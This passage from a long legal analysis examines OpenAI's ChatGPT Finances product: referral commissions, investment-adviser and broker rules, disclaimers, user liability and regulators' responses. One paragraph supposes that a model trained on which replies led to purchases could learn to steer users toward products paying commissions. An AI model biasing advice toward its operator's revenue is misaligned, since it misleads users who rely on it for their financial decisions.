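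Now suppose the Dining card's issuer pays OpenAI $200 for each approved applicant, and the Plain card's issuer pays nothing. She asks which card suits her, and ChatGPT recommends the Dining card because it pays 3% at restaurants. (The cards and the commission are invented, but comparison sites commonly earn money this way.)

LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, told readers that its rankings were objective. The FTC alleged that LendEDU sold higher positions to the companies it ranked, and that most reviews of LendEDU on an independent site came from employees, friends and family. In 2020 LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle the case.

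OpenAI could get into similar trouble if it took the $200 and presented the Dining card as simply the best choice. The FTC would argue that the commission matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the recommendation. OpenAI's statement that ads don't influence answers might make things worse. The statement could be literally true, since a commission isn't an ad. But the FTC looks at the overall impression a company creates, and most readers would take the statement to mean that nobody can buy a recommendation.

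A clear disclosure beside the recommendation would help OpenAI, but it wouldn't excuse a false claim that the Dining card earns this user more. The disclosure would also have to be hard to miss. In 2013 FTC staff told search engines to distinguish paid results clearly from unpaid ones, which is easier in a list of links than in a paragraph where a chatbot explains its choice. Similarly, OpenAI already requires advertisers that pass users on to other companies to say so prominently before they collect personal information.

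The FTC has already acted against a company owned by Intuit, OpenAI's partner, over approval odds like those in OpenAI's example. It alleged that from 2018 to 2021 Credit Karma, which Intuit bought in 2020, told people they were "pre-approved" for credit cards or had "90% odds" of approval, although lenders rejected almost a third of the "pre-approved" people who applied. Applying could also lower their credit scores. Credit Karma's experiments had shown that more people clicked on an offer when it said they were pre-approved than when it said their odds were excellent. The company agreed in 2022 to pay $3 million. If ChatGPT tells someone that a card issuer will probably accept her, OpenAI and Intuit will need evidence for that, even if the reply is worded casually.

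The CFPB once took a stricter view of commissions. In February 2024 it published a circular about comparison tools and lead generators, which sell companies the details of potential customers. The agency warned that a tool could be abusive if it steered people toward products because it earned more from them, citing the ban on taking unreasonable advantage of someone's reasonable reliance. On that theory, the $200 could be a problem even if everything in ChatGPT's reply were true.

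The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, but a later CFPB director or a state attorney general could still make the same argument from the statute.

For most home loans, the Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act of 1974 forbids anyone to pay or accept a fee for referring a borrower to a lender, even if they disclose it. Lenders can still buy ordinary ads, but they couldn't legally pay OpenAI $200 for each borrower ChatGPT refers. A credit card company may legally pay the same fee for each new cardholder if OpenAI honestly discloses it.

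### When the recommendation is a security

Suppose the same user asks about two funds that track the same index. One would cost her $360 a year more than the other, and the company that runs it would pay OpenAI $200 if she bought it.

If OpenAI is her investment adviser, its duty of loyalty requires it to refuse the $200 or disclose it. The Supreme Court laid the foundation for this in *SEC v. Capital Gains* (1963), when it held that the SEC could make a newsletter publisher disclose that it bought shares, recommended them to subscribers and sold them after the price rose. The law firm WSGR noted in an October 2023 article that the Court did not decide whether an adviser must ever eliminate a conflict instead. The SEC's 2019 interpretation says that some conflicts are too serious for disclosure to be adequate.

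The SEC also said that it isn't enough for a firm to warn clients that it "may" have a conflict when it already has one. A line in ChatGPT's terms about possible payments from partners would therefore not adequately disclose the $200. Even perfect disclosure wouldn't satisfy the separate duty of care, because it is hard to see how paying $360 more to track the same index could be in her best interest.

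The payment could also make OpenAI a broker. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 defines a broker as someone in the business of effecting securities transactions for others. Courts consider factors such as whether the person recommends investments or helps negotiate the sale. The SEC puts particular weight on pay that depends on a transaction, because such pay gives a salesperson a reason to push for one. But in *SEC v. Kramer* (2011), a federal judge in Florida held that this kind of pay was not enough by itself to make someone a broker.

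The way a brokerage pays for its ads in ChatGPT helps determine whether OpenAI is acting as a broker. If the brokerage pays $5 a click, OpenAI keeps the money whether or not the user opens an account, which is ordinary advertising. A fee for each new account that makes a trade is much closer to a broker's commission. A share of each purchase would be closer still, especially if ChatGPT had just recommended the investment. OpenAI says ChatGPT isn't a broker-dealer. That is probably right for now, because ChatGPT can't trade in linked accounts and there is no sign that anyone pays OpenAI for trades.

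A broker must register with the SEC and usually join FINRA, the industry's own regulator. It must also follow Regulation Best Interest, a 2019 rule. WSGR explains that the rule requires a broker to act in an ordinary customer's best interest when making a recommendation, without putting its own interests first. This duty is close to an adviser's, but it applies at the time of the recommendation.

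### The rule that the SEC dropped

Disclosure works best when a company knows how its interests affect its advice, but OpenAI might not know. If it trained a model partly on which replies led to purchases, the model could learn to favor products that pay commissions without anyone at OpenAI intending it. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI trains its models this way.

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule for roughly this problem. It covered technology that advisers and brokers use to "optimize for, predict, guide, forecast, or direct investment-related behaviors or outcomes". A firm would have had to check whether the technology took the firm's own interests into account and whether that put those interests ahead of the investor's. If it did, the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralize its effect, and disclosing it to the client would not have been enough.

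In the example of the two funds, the proposal would have required OpenAI to find out whether the $200 fee affected ChatGPT's recommendation. If it did, OpenAI could have retrained the model or given up the fee. But the proposal applied only to firms registered, or required to register, as advisers or brokers, so OpenAI could still have argued that it was neither. The proposal would not have covered the credit cards.

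WSGR, a law firm that represents startups, complained that the definition seemed broad enough to include an Excel spreadsheet and that the cost of complying could keep startups out of the market. Criticism from a subcommittee of the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee is more telling, because the committee's job is to look after investors. In November 2023, the subcommittee recommended narrowing the rule to focus on technology that interacts directly with investors, a description that still fits ChatGPT well.

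The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, less than two months after Paul Atkins became its chair. Chris Stanley, a compliance specialist who works with investment advisers, wrote that it "will not be missed", but stressed that advisers' existing duties apply when they use AI. The critics were right that the proposal covered too much, but the SEC had a good reason to doubt that disclosure would be enough for chatbots. A user who read that OpenAI receives fees from some fund companies would not be able to tell whether a fee had changed the answer she got.

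| Rule | The card that pays OpenAI $200 | The fund that pays OpenAI $200 |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Don't imply that the advice is neutral, or that the card earns her more | The same, for the fund |
| Ban on abusive practices | Don't take unreasonable advantage of her reliance | The same, at least until OpenAI registers with the SEC |
| Investment adviser's duty | Probably nothing, since a card isn't a security | Refuse or fully disclose the fee, and recommend only what is in her best interest |
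| Broker rules | Nothing | Probably register, then act in her best interest |
| The SEC's dropped proposal | Nothing | Remove the fee's influence on the answer, if OpenAI had to register |

### A finance feature without ads

Anthropic has avoided part of this problem by promising not to show ads in Claude Personal Finance or train on users' financial conversations there. PYMNTS reports that the product also has fewer investment and credit features than Finances, which leaves fewer places for a paid recommendation to appear. By PYMNTS's count, 4% of consumers who use AI to manage money use Claude, compared with 15% for ChatGPT.

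A company can keep ads out of a product and still take referral fees, so Anthropic's promise would be stronger if it ruled out both. Anthropic could also change its policy for future conversations, and may face more pressure to find new revenue after its planned stock market listing. OpenAI offers ad-free plans to paying users, and a free version without ads that has lower usage limits.

### Bias that nobody paid for

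Chatbots can favor particular companies without being paid to. In September, *Why AI models favor fintechs over traditional banks* (Crosman, 2026) reported on a test of conversations about small-business banking in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity recommended Mercury, a financial technology company, far more often than they recommended licensed financial institutions.

That preference could matter to a business owner because companies like Mercury have typically kept customers' money at partner banks. Deposit insurance covers the failure of the bank, but not of a company between the bank and the customer. In 2024 the collapse of Synapse, one such intermediary, cut tens of thousands of people off from their savings. Mercury may still be the best choice for many small firms, and the test doesn't show otherwise, but a good adviser would explain how it differs from a bank.

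AI models don't always favor small financial technology companies. In a July study of consumer banking questions, JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, got nearly a third of the models' "mindshare" (Crosman, 2026, *JPMorgan owns AI answers. Here's how rivals can compete*). The study included Claude as well as ChatGPT, so an ad-free chatbot isn't necessarily neutral. The most likely explanation for both results is that models repeat the names that appear most often in their training data and web searches. For consumer accounts, that may be the biggest bank, and for startups, a company that other startups write about.

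A bank could pay a marketing firm to publish many online articles recommending its accounts, in the hope that chatbots will repeat the recommendations. OpenAI would receive no money and might never find out, so it would have no payment to disclose. If the articles were fake reviews, the FTC could take action against the bank.

Disclosure rules can do little about a bias that nobody paid for. An adviser's duty of care could address one, but it covers only investments. To act against bias in checking account recommendations, a regulator would have to show that OpenAI had misled people or treated them unfairly, for instance by promoting ChatGPT's comparisons as impartial after finding in its own tests that they weren't.

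## What do OpenAI's disclaimers say, and would they protect it?

OpenAI warns Finances users in several places not to treat ChatGPT as a professional adviser. Those warnings would probably do little to stop a regulator, because the laws that matter most depend on what a company does and the overall impression it creates. They would help OpenAI much more against a user trying to recover losses.

### The wording

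Most of the warnings are in documents OpenAI wrote for ChatGPT in general. The *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to every personal account and took effect four and a half months before Finances launched. The *Service terms* (2026) add conditions for particular products, and the *Usage policies* (2026) list what people may not do with OpenAI's models.

| Where | Date | OpenAI's words |
|---|---|---|
| Launch page | 15 May 2026 | ChatGPT is "not a replacement for professional financial advice" |
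| Finances help page | Mid-November 2026 version | ChatGPT is "not a fiduciary, registered investment adviser, broker-dealer, tax preparer, or law firm"; "You are responsible for your financial decisions" |
| Terms of use | 1 January 2026 | Users rely on output "at your sole risk" and not "as a substitute for professional advice" |
| Service terms | 13 November 2026 | "OpenAI does not provide financial or investment advice through Financial Services" |
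| Usage policies | 20 November 2026 | No "building or offering AI tools" that give others tailored advice requiring a license, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved |

The service terms contain the most direct denial, but it may not apply to Finances. OpenAI defines "Financial Services" there as its financial plugins and ChatGPT for Financial Services. The latter is a separate product for finance professionals, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services*. OpenAI doesn't define the plugins, though the same section mentions credit scores, which Finances offers. OpenAI's *Terms & policies*, an index of its legal documents, lists separate terms for Wallet and the professional product, but none named for Finances. California law governs the contract, and if the wording remains ambiguous, the state's courts can interpret it against OpenAI because OpenAI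 wrote it.

OpenAI's help page lists acting as an adviser among the things ChatGPT cannot do, alongside moving money and making trades. OpenAI can stop ChatGPT from moving money by leaving out that feature, but whether ChatGPT acts as an adviser is a legal question that OpenAI can't settle that way. The page also says ChatGPT's replies are for "informational and planning purposes only". "Planning" is an unfortunate word to use here because the SEC staff's main paper on the subject is about financial planners.

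OpenAI's terms of use forbid users to do anything with ChatGPT's output about someone that might have a "legal or material impact" on that individual. If a court read this literally, Finances would be nearly unusable, because even a plan to pay off a user's own mortgage is output about a person and could have a material impact on them. OpenAI's examples, such as credit and employment decisions, suggest that it was thinking of decisions about other people. But such general terms fit poorly with a product that exists to help users make important decisions.

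### "More personal and complete"

On the launch page, OpenAI promises guidance that is "more personal and complete" and, further down, warns that ChatGPT doesn't replace professional advice. The two statements are compatible, because a reply can be more complete than ChatGPT's earlier ones and still fall well short of what a planner would provide.

The sample reply on the same page is harder to reconcile with the warning. ChatGPT opens its savings plan with "Here's the plan I'd use for the next few months", sets a cap or target for four of the five spending categories and ends with the best version of the plan. The reply doesn't mention professional advice. Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI says a helpful answer should be clear about uncertainty and assumptions. The sample explains that it relies mostly on February to April because May had barely begun, but it doesn't indicate that its savings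 estimates might be wrong.

The Next Web said the risk lies in the gap between what the product looks like and what it legally is. That seems right. The gap is widest in the chat, where people make their decisions, and a warning on a help page does little for users who never open that page.

### OpenAI's rule for other companies

An earlier version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* barred people from using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. OpenAI's changelog shows no revision between October 2025 and October 2026, so this was presumably the rule when Finances launched. Under a strict reading, a user who asked ChatGPT for tailored investment advice might have been breaking the rule while OpenAI was suggesting that users ask about the biggest risk in their portfolios.

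The rule never stopped ChatGPT from answering. After press reports in November 2025 that OpenAI had banned such advice, its head of health AI, Karan Singhal, replied that the rule was not new and that "model behaviour remains unchanged" (Kanchwala, 2025, *No Change In Our Terms*). In *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, the law firm Baker Donelson similarly interpreted the revisions as essentially an attempt to limit liability. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, the lawyer Brenda Leong defended the general idea, saying people have some responsibility to understand that a machine isn't their lawyer, doctor or financial adviser.

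The new wording, in force since 20 November, is aimed at people who build or offer AI tools for others, which removes the problem for ordinary users asking about their own money. But it fits OpenAI itself rather well, because Finances is an AI tool that gives other people tailored advice. OpenAI isn't breaking its policy, which binds only its customers, but it must either maintain that nothing ChatGPT says about a linked portfolio requires a license or admit that it is selling what it forbids others to build. Before launch, a startup using OpenAI's models to make the same portfolio reviewer would have to settle whether its advice required a license.

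OpenAI might point to the 50 or so finance professionals who helped it evaluate Finances. However, they graded the model on test tasks, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that any of them reviews the answers users receive. A regulator could quote the policy as evidence that OpenAI knows tailored advice sometimes needs a license, though that wouldn't prove that ChatGPT's advice needs one.

### Why the SEC could ignore the disclaimers

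The disclaimers help OpenAI argue that it doesn't present itself as an investment adviser, but that is only one part of the test for being one, and a company can meet the test in other ways.

If OpenAI is an adviser, its contract can't change that. Section 215 of the Investment Advisers Act voids any provision "binding any person to waive compliance" with the Act.

The terms of use could get OpenAI into further trouble. Advisers sometimes put a "hedge clause" in client contracts to limit their liability for mistakes. In its 2019 interpretation of advisers' duties, the SEC said that an adviser may rarely, if ever, use such a clause with a retail client to exclude claims that the client cannot legally give up. The SEC worries that the client will believe the clause and never complain.

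In 2022 the SEC fined an advisory firm, Comprehensive Capital Management, $50,000 over a clause that limited its liability to gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing. The firm had added that clients might still have rights under securities laws, but the SEC did not think this was enough for ordinary investors. OpenAI's terms similarly limit its liability only "to the maximum extent permitted by applicable law", and few users would know what that extent is. This clause protects OpenAI as a software company, but could count as a violation if OpenAI turned out to be an adviser.

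The disclaimers may matter more under the retirement-plan rules, where OpenAI could cite them as evidence that it never agreed to make ChatGPT's advice a primary basis for anyone's investment decisions. But users only agree not to treat output as a "sole source of truth" or as a substitute for professional advice. Someone who also glances at a fund's website could follow the first instruction and still rely mainly on ChatGPT.

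### The FTC and the "robot lawyer"

A misleading advertisement can violate FTC law even if its small print is true. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company mailed checks for about $3.50 and signed up anyone who cashed one for a monthly internet service. The back of the check explained this, but the Ninth Circuit still found the mailing deceptive because people would reasonably take it for a refund or rebate.

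The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) case against DoNotPay shows how the agency treats claims that AI can do a professional's work. The FTC's *Complaint* alleges that DoNotPay advertised its legal-help subscription as "the world's first robot lawyer" without ever testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer or hiring lawyers to check its work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC finalized the settlement in January 2025.

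The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars DoNotPay from claiming, "expressly or by implication", that its service performs like a professional unless it has reliable evidence that meets the standards of that profession. The order also covers professional services other than law, including accounting and consulting, as the FTC confirmed in a letter to public commenters on the settlement. It binds only DoNotPay, but it is a good guide to what the FTC would ask of another company.

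OpenAI is in a much better position than DoNotPay was, because it doesn't call ChatGPT a robot financial adviser and it had professionals test the product. The FTC order doesn't discuss disclaimers, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI's would help. If the FTC argued that Finances implies professional quality, OpenAI could cite the launch-page warning, which is in plain English and ordinary type. OpenAI would have a weaker case if it had to prove that quality, because a score of 79 on an unpublished test with no human comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT performs like a planner.

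The sample savings plan is a more promising target. When ChatGPT makes a mistake in a private conversation, OpenAI can argue that the reply isn't its own statement. It can't easily say that about a reply it selected and published to promote the product. A reader would take away that Finances had found this user about $705 a month, when the figures support about $300. Telling that reader to consult a professional doesn't correct the number. (OpenAI could fix this in an afternoon, and the FTC has bigger problems, so a case over one demonstration is unlikely.)

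### Do people heed warnings?

People rarely read terms of service. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to join a made-up social network. Its terms included clauses like one that made members give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of the students missed them.

Short warnings in plain sight don't necessarily work either. In *Worthless Warnings?* (2010), Mercer, Palmiter and Taha tested the standard notice in mutual fund advertisements that past performance does not guarantee future results. People who saw it were as keen to invest in the fund as people who saw no warning. A blunter notice that high past returns generally don't last did make people less keen to invest. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people a language model's help with logic and estimation problems and tested three ways of discouraging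 blind trust, including a disclaimer. These reduced reliance on wrong answers but generally didn't make people better at judging when to trust the model.

None of these experiments tested warnings on a chatbot's answers about money, but they suggest that OpenAI's general statement about professional advice would change few decisions, and that a specific warning, such as "I haven't checked the tax rules for your state", might do better. The FTC could use evidence like this, because deception depends on what people understand. It would be less useful to a user suing under the contract, since courts routinely enforce terms the user never read, provided the user had fair notice of them and agreed.

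### An $8,000 mistake

Suppose a Plus subscriber leaves her job at 56 and needs $80,000 from her 401(k). Withdrawals before age 59½ usually carry a 10% federal tax penalty. People who leave an employer in or after the year they turn 55 are exempt, but only for money withdrawn directly from that employer's plan. ChatGPT describes the exemption correctly but omits this limit. It tells her to roll the account into an IRA and then withdraw the money "penalty-free". She does, and the next spring she learns that she owes an $8,000 penalty.

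Most investment losses are harder to blame on bad advice than this one. If ChatGPT had told her to sell a fund that later went up, she would have to prove that the advice was careless when she got it. Here the answer was already wrong when ChatGPT gave it, and she would have owed no penalty if she had taken the money directly from the plan.

A claim for breach of contract would probably fail, because OpenAI provides its services "as is" and does not warrant that they are accurate.

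Negligence is more plausible, but she would have to show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care. California courts are reluctant to find one when the only harm is financial and a contract already covers the relationship. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), the state's supreme court ruled that a homeowner could not sue a bank for negligence over how it handled his request to change his loan. Professional advisers are a well-known exception, so she would argue that ChatGPT gives professional advice, which OpenAI has denied in every document she agreed to.

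Courts have also tended to protect publishers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick and eat wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit, applying California law, held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy and that the ideas in a book are not a product. But it distinguished aeronautical charts, which it compared to a compass, and suggested that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be similar. A general explanation of retirement accounts resembles the encyclopedia, but advice on what to do next based on her 401(k) balance looks more like the chart.

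The subscriber's best claim may be negligent misrepresentation, which depends heavily on whether she was justified in relying on the answer. OpenAI's warnings have already helped it on a related question in a defamation case. In 2023 ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings meant that a reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. The judge also treated the warnings as evidence that OpenAI had not been negligent. But the journalist had good reason to doubt the answer and soon found that it was false. The subscriber believed the answer she got, and OpenAI had promoted the product as a way to plan big decisions.

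A Canadian tribunal took a less forgiving view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his trip, although another page on the airline's website said he couldn't. The tribunal saw no reason he should have to check one part of the site against another, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. The decision doesn't bind American courts, and the chatbot was describing the airline's own fares, which Air Canada knows better than OpenAI knows the tax code.

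### Would Section 230 help?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. So a person defamed on a social network usually has to sue the user who wrote the post. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT only recombines what other people have written.

This is a difficult argument, because a company loses the protection if it is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. OpenAI built and runs ChatGPT, which composed the advice that this subscriber roll over her account and withdraw $80,000 rather than copying it from a website. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the section doesn't protect content an AI generates, and the two lawmakers who wrote it, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said the same. OpenAI's argument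 would be stronger if ChatGPT had accurately quoted a mistaken web page. No appeals court appears to have decided the issue for a chatbot.

Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a company that developed or used an AI system also can't defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI could still argue that the subscriber was partly to blame, since the IRS explains the rule on its website and, with $80,000 involved, the subscriber should have called someone to check.

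### From $8,000 to $240

Even if she proved her case, OpenAI's terms cap its liability at the greater of $100 or what she paid for the service in the previous 12 months. At $20 a month for Plus, the cap is $240, or 3% of her loss. A Pro subscriber paying $200 a month could get up to $2,400, and a Free user up to $100. The terms also exclude "consequential" losses, and OpenAI would probably argue that a tax penalty is one.

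She could argue that the cap doesn't apply to a negligence claim because it covers only liability "under these Terms". California's Civil Code also prevents companies from contracting out of responsibility for fraud, willful injury or violations of law. A model's unintentional mistake is neither fraud nor willful injury, but the rule on violations of law could matter if OpenAI had been giving investment advice without a license that state law required. And since *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), which concerned a release that a hospital patient had signed on admission, California courts have refused to enforce some waivers for services of great public importance. Like the hospital, ChatGPT is open to everyone on standard terms, but few judges would call it a necessity. The cap would probably survive an ordinary negligence claim.

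Then she has to find somewhere to bring the case. The terms send most disputes to private arbitration, after a 60-day attempt to settle, and rule out class actions. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. That is little use for Finances, because anyone who joined ChatGPT before mid-April had missed that deadline by the time the feature launched. (OpenAI also allows 30 days to opt out of any change to the arbitration terms.)

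The exception for small claims court may be more useful. California lets individuals claim up to $12,500 there without a lawyer, which is enough for her $8,000. In arbitration, if 1,000 users had received the same wrong answer and hired the same lawyers, the terms would group their cases into 20 batches of 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. That could put some pressure on OpenAI to settle, though less than a class action would.

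None of this restricts a regulator. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that an employee's agreement to arbitrate didn't stop a federal agency from suing the employer and seeking money for the employee, because the agency hadn't signed the agreement. If the FTC or a state brought a case over Finances, it could ask for refunds for many users at once without regard to the $240 cap.

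### If a human adviser had said it

A client who got the same wrong answer from a registered investment adviser would also have trouble suing under the Advisers Act, which doesn't let private clients recover damages. Like a ChatGPT user, she would have to rely on state law, but she would start from a much better position.

| Issue | ChatGPT Plus user | Client of a registered adviser |
|---|---|---|
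| Did the company owe her care? | Disputed | Yes |
| "Don't rely on this" | Probably counts against her | Of little use, since she paid for advice to rely on |
| Limit on damages | $240, if the cap holds | A cap could itself break the law |
| Proof of what she was told | Her chat history, if she kept it | Written advice, which the adviser generally has to keep for five years |
| Where she can bring the claim | Small claims court or individual arbitration | Court or arbitration, depending on her contract |

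The adviser's client might still face arbitration. A 2023 SEC report found that about 61% of registered advisers with retail clients had mandatory arbitration clauses in their contracts. A one-person firm might also be unable to pay, which wouldn't be a concern with OpenAI. And the adviser could argue that a question about tax penalties was outside the agreed service. Still, the client could realistically aim to recover $8,000, while the ChatGPT user would probably recover no more than her subscription fees.

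OpenAI could accept more responsibility without guaranteeing every answer. Intuit, its planned partner for tax and credit cards, has long promised TurboTax customers that it will pay any penalty and interest caused by a calculation error in its software. That guarantee wouldn't cover bad advice about an IRA, but a similar promise from OpenAI could cover arithmetic errors in a savings plan.

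## How have regulators, lawmakers, banks and consumer advocates responded?

No US regulator appears to have publicly acted against Finances, or named it in a statement, in the nearly seven months since OpenAI launched it. The closest response came at the start of December, when New York's financial regulator, NYDFS, asked for information about AI agents that deal with consumers' money. Most other responses concern AI in general or OpenAI's conduct elsewhere.

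| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | What it was about |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | House Democrats | Questioned the SEC about AI agents | AI financial advice in general |
| 12 June | State attorneys general | Served OpenAI with a subpoena | OpenAI on other grounds, with some overlap |
| 26 June | Head of NYDFS | Spoke about AI agents that buy and borrow | AI in finance in general |
| 23 September | 26 attorneys general | Asked Congress to regulate AI | AI safety |
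| October | SEC officials | Addressed advisers' use of AI and AI-related fraud | AI in finance in general |
| 9 November (report) | New York consumer officials | Warned against giving chatbots private information | Chatbots in general |
| 17 November | New York attorney general | Announced an AI enforcement unit | AI in general |
| Week of 30 November | NYDFS | Asked firms about consumer-facing AI agents | AI financial advice in general |

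### Federal agencies question the firms they already supervise

The SEC has addressed AI mainly as a tool that registered firms use. In October its director of investment management told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026), and SEC examiners are already asking advisers about AI.

If an adviser pastes a client's holdings into ChatGPT and passes on its suggestion to sell a fund, an SEC examiner could ask the adviser how she checked the suggestion. But if the client links the account with those holdings to ChatGPT and gets the same suggestion directly, the SEC has no registered firm to examine unless it first decides that OpenAI should have registered.

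Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the SEC's enforcement chief is looking for people who use AI to deceive social media users and for companies that don't properly disclose how they use AI. Neither description fits a chatbot that gives careless advice. The focus on disclosure could still matter to OpenAI, which filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public. A prospectus has to describe significant legal risks, so OpenAI's lawyers may have to decide whether Finances is one of them.

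In June, bank regulators began asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Yet the same agencies spent the year excluding AI agents from their guidance, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). A bank that built its own version of Finances would therefore face questions about it with little written guidance on how to answer them. OpenAI doesn't face these examinations because it isn't a bank.

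FINRA has authority only over its member brokerage firms and the people who work for them. In December 2025, before Finances existed, it warned those firms in its annual oversight report that AI agents might act beyond what a user intended.

The FTC doesn't have that limit, but its known interest in ChatGPT concerns other issues. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Three months later it canceled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing tool it had accused of making fake reviews easy to produce. The agency said the order unduly burdened AI innovation. A wrong answer about a user's debts is a different problem from a customer misusing a writing tool, but the decision suggests that the FTC's current leaders would want a strong case before suing an AI company.

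None of this amounts to approval. Agencies usually keep investigations secret, so one of them could be investigating Finances now. The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could still bring a case in May 2031, under a different president and SEC chair, over advice ChatGPT gave on launch day. OpenAI would probably reply that the agency had watched a heavily promoted product for years without objecting. That might persuade a judge to reduce a penalty, but it wouldn't change the legal definition of an investment adviser.

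Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has told consumers that if they rely on general-purpose AI tools, they can't use the ombudsman or the compensation scheme that cover regulated advice. It was responding to a November 2025 report by the consumer group Which?, which had asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. Neither tool noticed the deliberate error in the question, as the limit was £20,000. Since April 2026 Britain has also had a category called targeted support, in which authorized firms can suggest investments to groups of customers with similar circumstances without giving each customer full individual advice. US law has no direct equivalent, so an American company that wants to offer something between a newsletter and an adviser has to argue over which of the two its service more closely resembles.

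### How much can the CFPB still do?

The CFPB has the clearest federal claim to regulate advice on budgets and debt, but it has lost much of its capacity to do so. In April 2025 its leaders tried to dismiss about 1,500 employees, nearly 90% of its staff, which started a long court fight. Under a memo issued that month, the remaining staff were to halve the number of examinations, shift their attention back to banks, and give lower priority to consumer data and digital payments. The last two changes are relevant to Finances because it is a nonbank product built on consumer data.

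In July 2025 Congress also cut the maximum the CFPB may draw from the Federal Reserve from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's 2009 expenses, adjusted for inflation. Even with the lower cap, the administration resisted requesting the money, and a case over the funding was still on appeal in May.

The agency is still working on its open banking rule, so it can write rules when its leaders want to. Designating OpenAI for supervision would take much less work than writing a rule, but the agency would then send examiners into a technology company to test its advice on credit cards and overdrafts. That is nearly the opposite of the approach in the 2025 memo, under which states were expected to take on more of the work.

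### New York's questions

The New York Department of Financial Services has requested information about consumer-facing AI agents, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). The request covers agents deployed by financial firms, AI developers and other financial technology companies, so OpenAI is among the companies whose products interest the department.

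Finances is a borderline example of an agent because it can't act on its own advice. But the department lists managing finances and comparing products among the things consumers already do with agents, and says financial institutions are using agents to give personalized advice. ChatGPT Wallet is a clearer example because it can pay for things. If OpenAI answered only for Wallet, it would leave out Finances, which does most of the advising.

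The request has four groups of questions. For each group, the table lists something about Finances that OpenAI hasn't made public or clear and that a full answer could include.

| Area of the request | What OpenAI could clear up |
|---|---|
| Use cases, benefits and risks | How often ChatGPT's savings and debt figures are wrong |
| Data use and training | Whether OpenAI may train on a synced payment that never comes up in a chat |
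| Agent actions and controls | Whether advice from Finances can lead to a purchase through Wallet, and what the user must approve |
| Cybersecurity risks | Whether people who link accounts will have to use a second login step |

New York regulators also want to know who pays when an AI assistant recommends a credit card or bank account, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026). OpenAI hasn't yet launched the card applications it plans with Intuit, so it could still design them without commissions, or decide how to disclose commissions, before it has any revenue from them to protect. A useful answer to the regulators would also cover what partners such as Intuit earn.

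Kaitlin Asrow, the acting superintendent of NYDFS, said the answers will inform future policy. A request for information normally doesn't compel anyone to reply, and it creates no new duty. Companies also choose what to emphasize, so the department may hear more about benefits than error rates. Banks, advocates and rivals can supply some of the missing information, but only OpenAI can say how often ChatGPT is wrong about linked accounts.

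### Who answers when software makes the choice?

Asrow had already indicated some of her concerns on 26 June at a Federal Reserve Bank of New York conference, as Pizzolato (2026) reported in *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*. She spoke mostly about agents that buy things or arrange credit. *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*, by the law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie, reports that she acknowledged regulators' unease about transactions that no person actively approves. She also said there was no single correct way to deploy such agents, though there were many wrong ones.

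NYDFS hasn't decided who should be liable when an agent makes a mistake. The law firm Ashurst Perkins Coie expects it to hold the regulated company behind the product liable, because it has already told the firms it supervises that they can't hand their compliance duties to a supplier. Under that approach, a lender would be liable if an agent signed someone up for an installment loan without showing the terms. New York has not proposed such a rule.

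The approach would work reasonably well for some future versions of ChatGPT's advice. Suppose ChatGPT helps a user apply for a loan from a lender licensed in New York and gets the interest rate wrong. The department could require the lender to make sure she gets the correct rate before she signs, whatever the chatbot said. The lender would then have a reason to require accuracy in its contract with OpenAI.

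NYDFS's oversight through the companies it regulates works much less well for Finances as it is now. If a user follows a savings plan that overstates what she can afford and overdraws her account, nobody has sold her a product, and the only regulated company involved is her bank, which only carried out her transfer. Credit card oversight also has a gap, because many of the largest issuers are national banks, which a federal agency supervises and NYDFS mostly can't.

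New York could also use its Financial Services Law, which lets the superintendent penalize intentional misrepresentation about financial products and services, including by some companies that the Department of Financial Services doesn't license. The law could cover a company that knowingly lied about commissions, but it would rarely cover an honest mistake in a budget.

### The attorneys general

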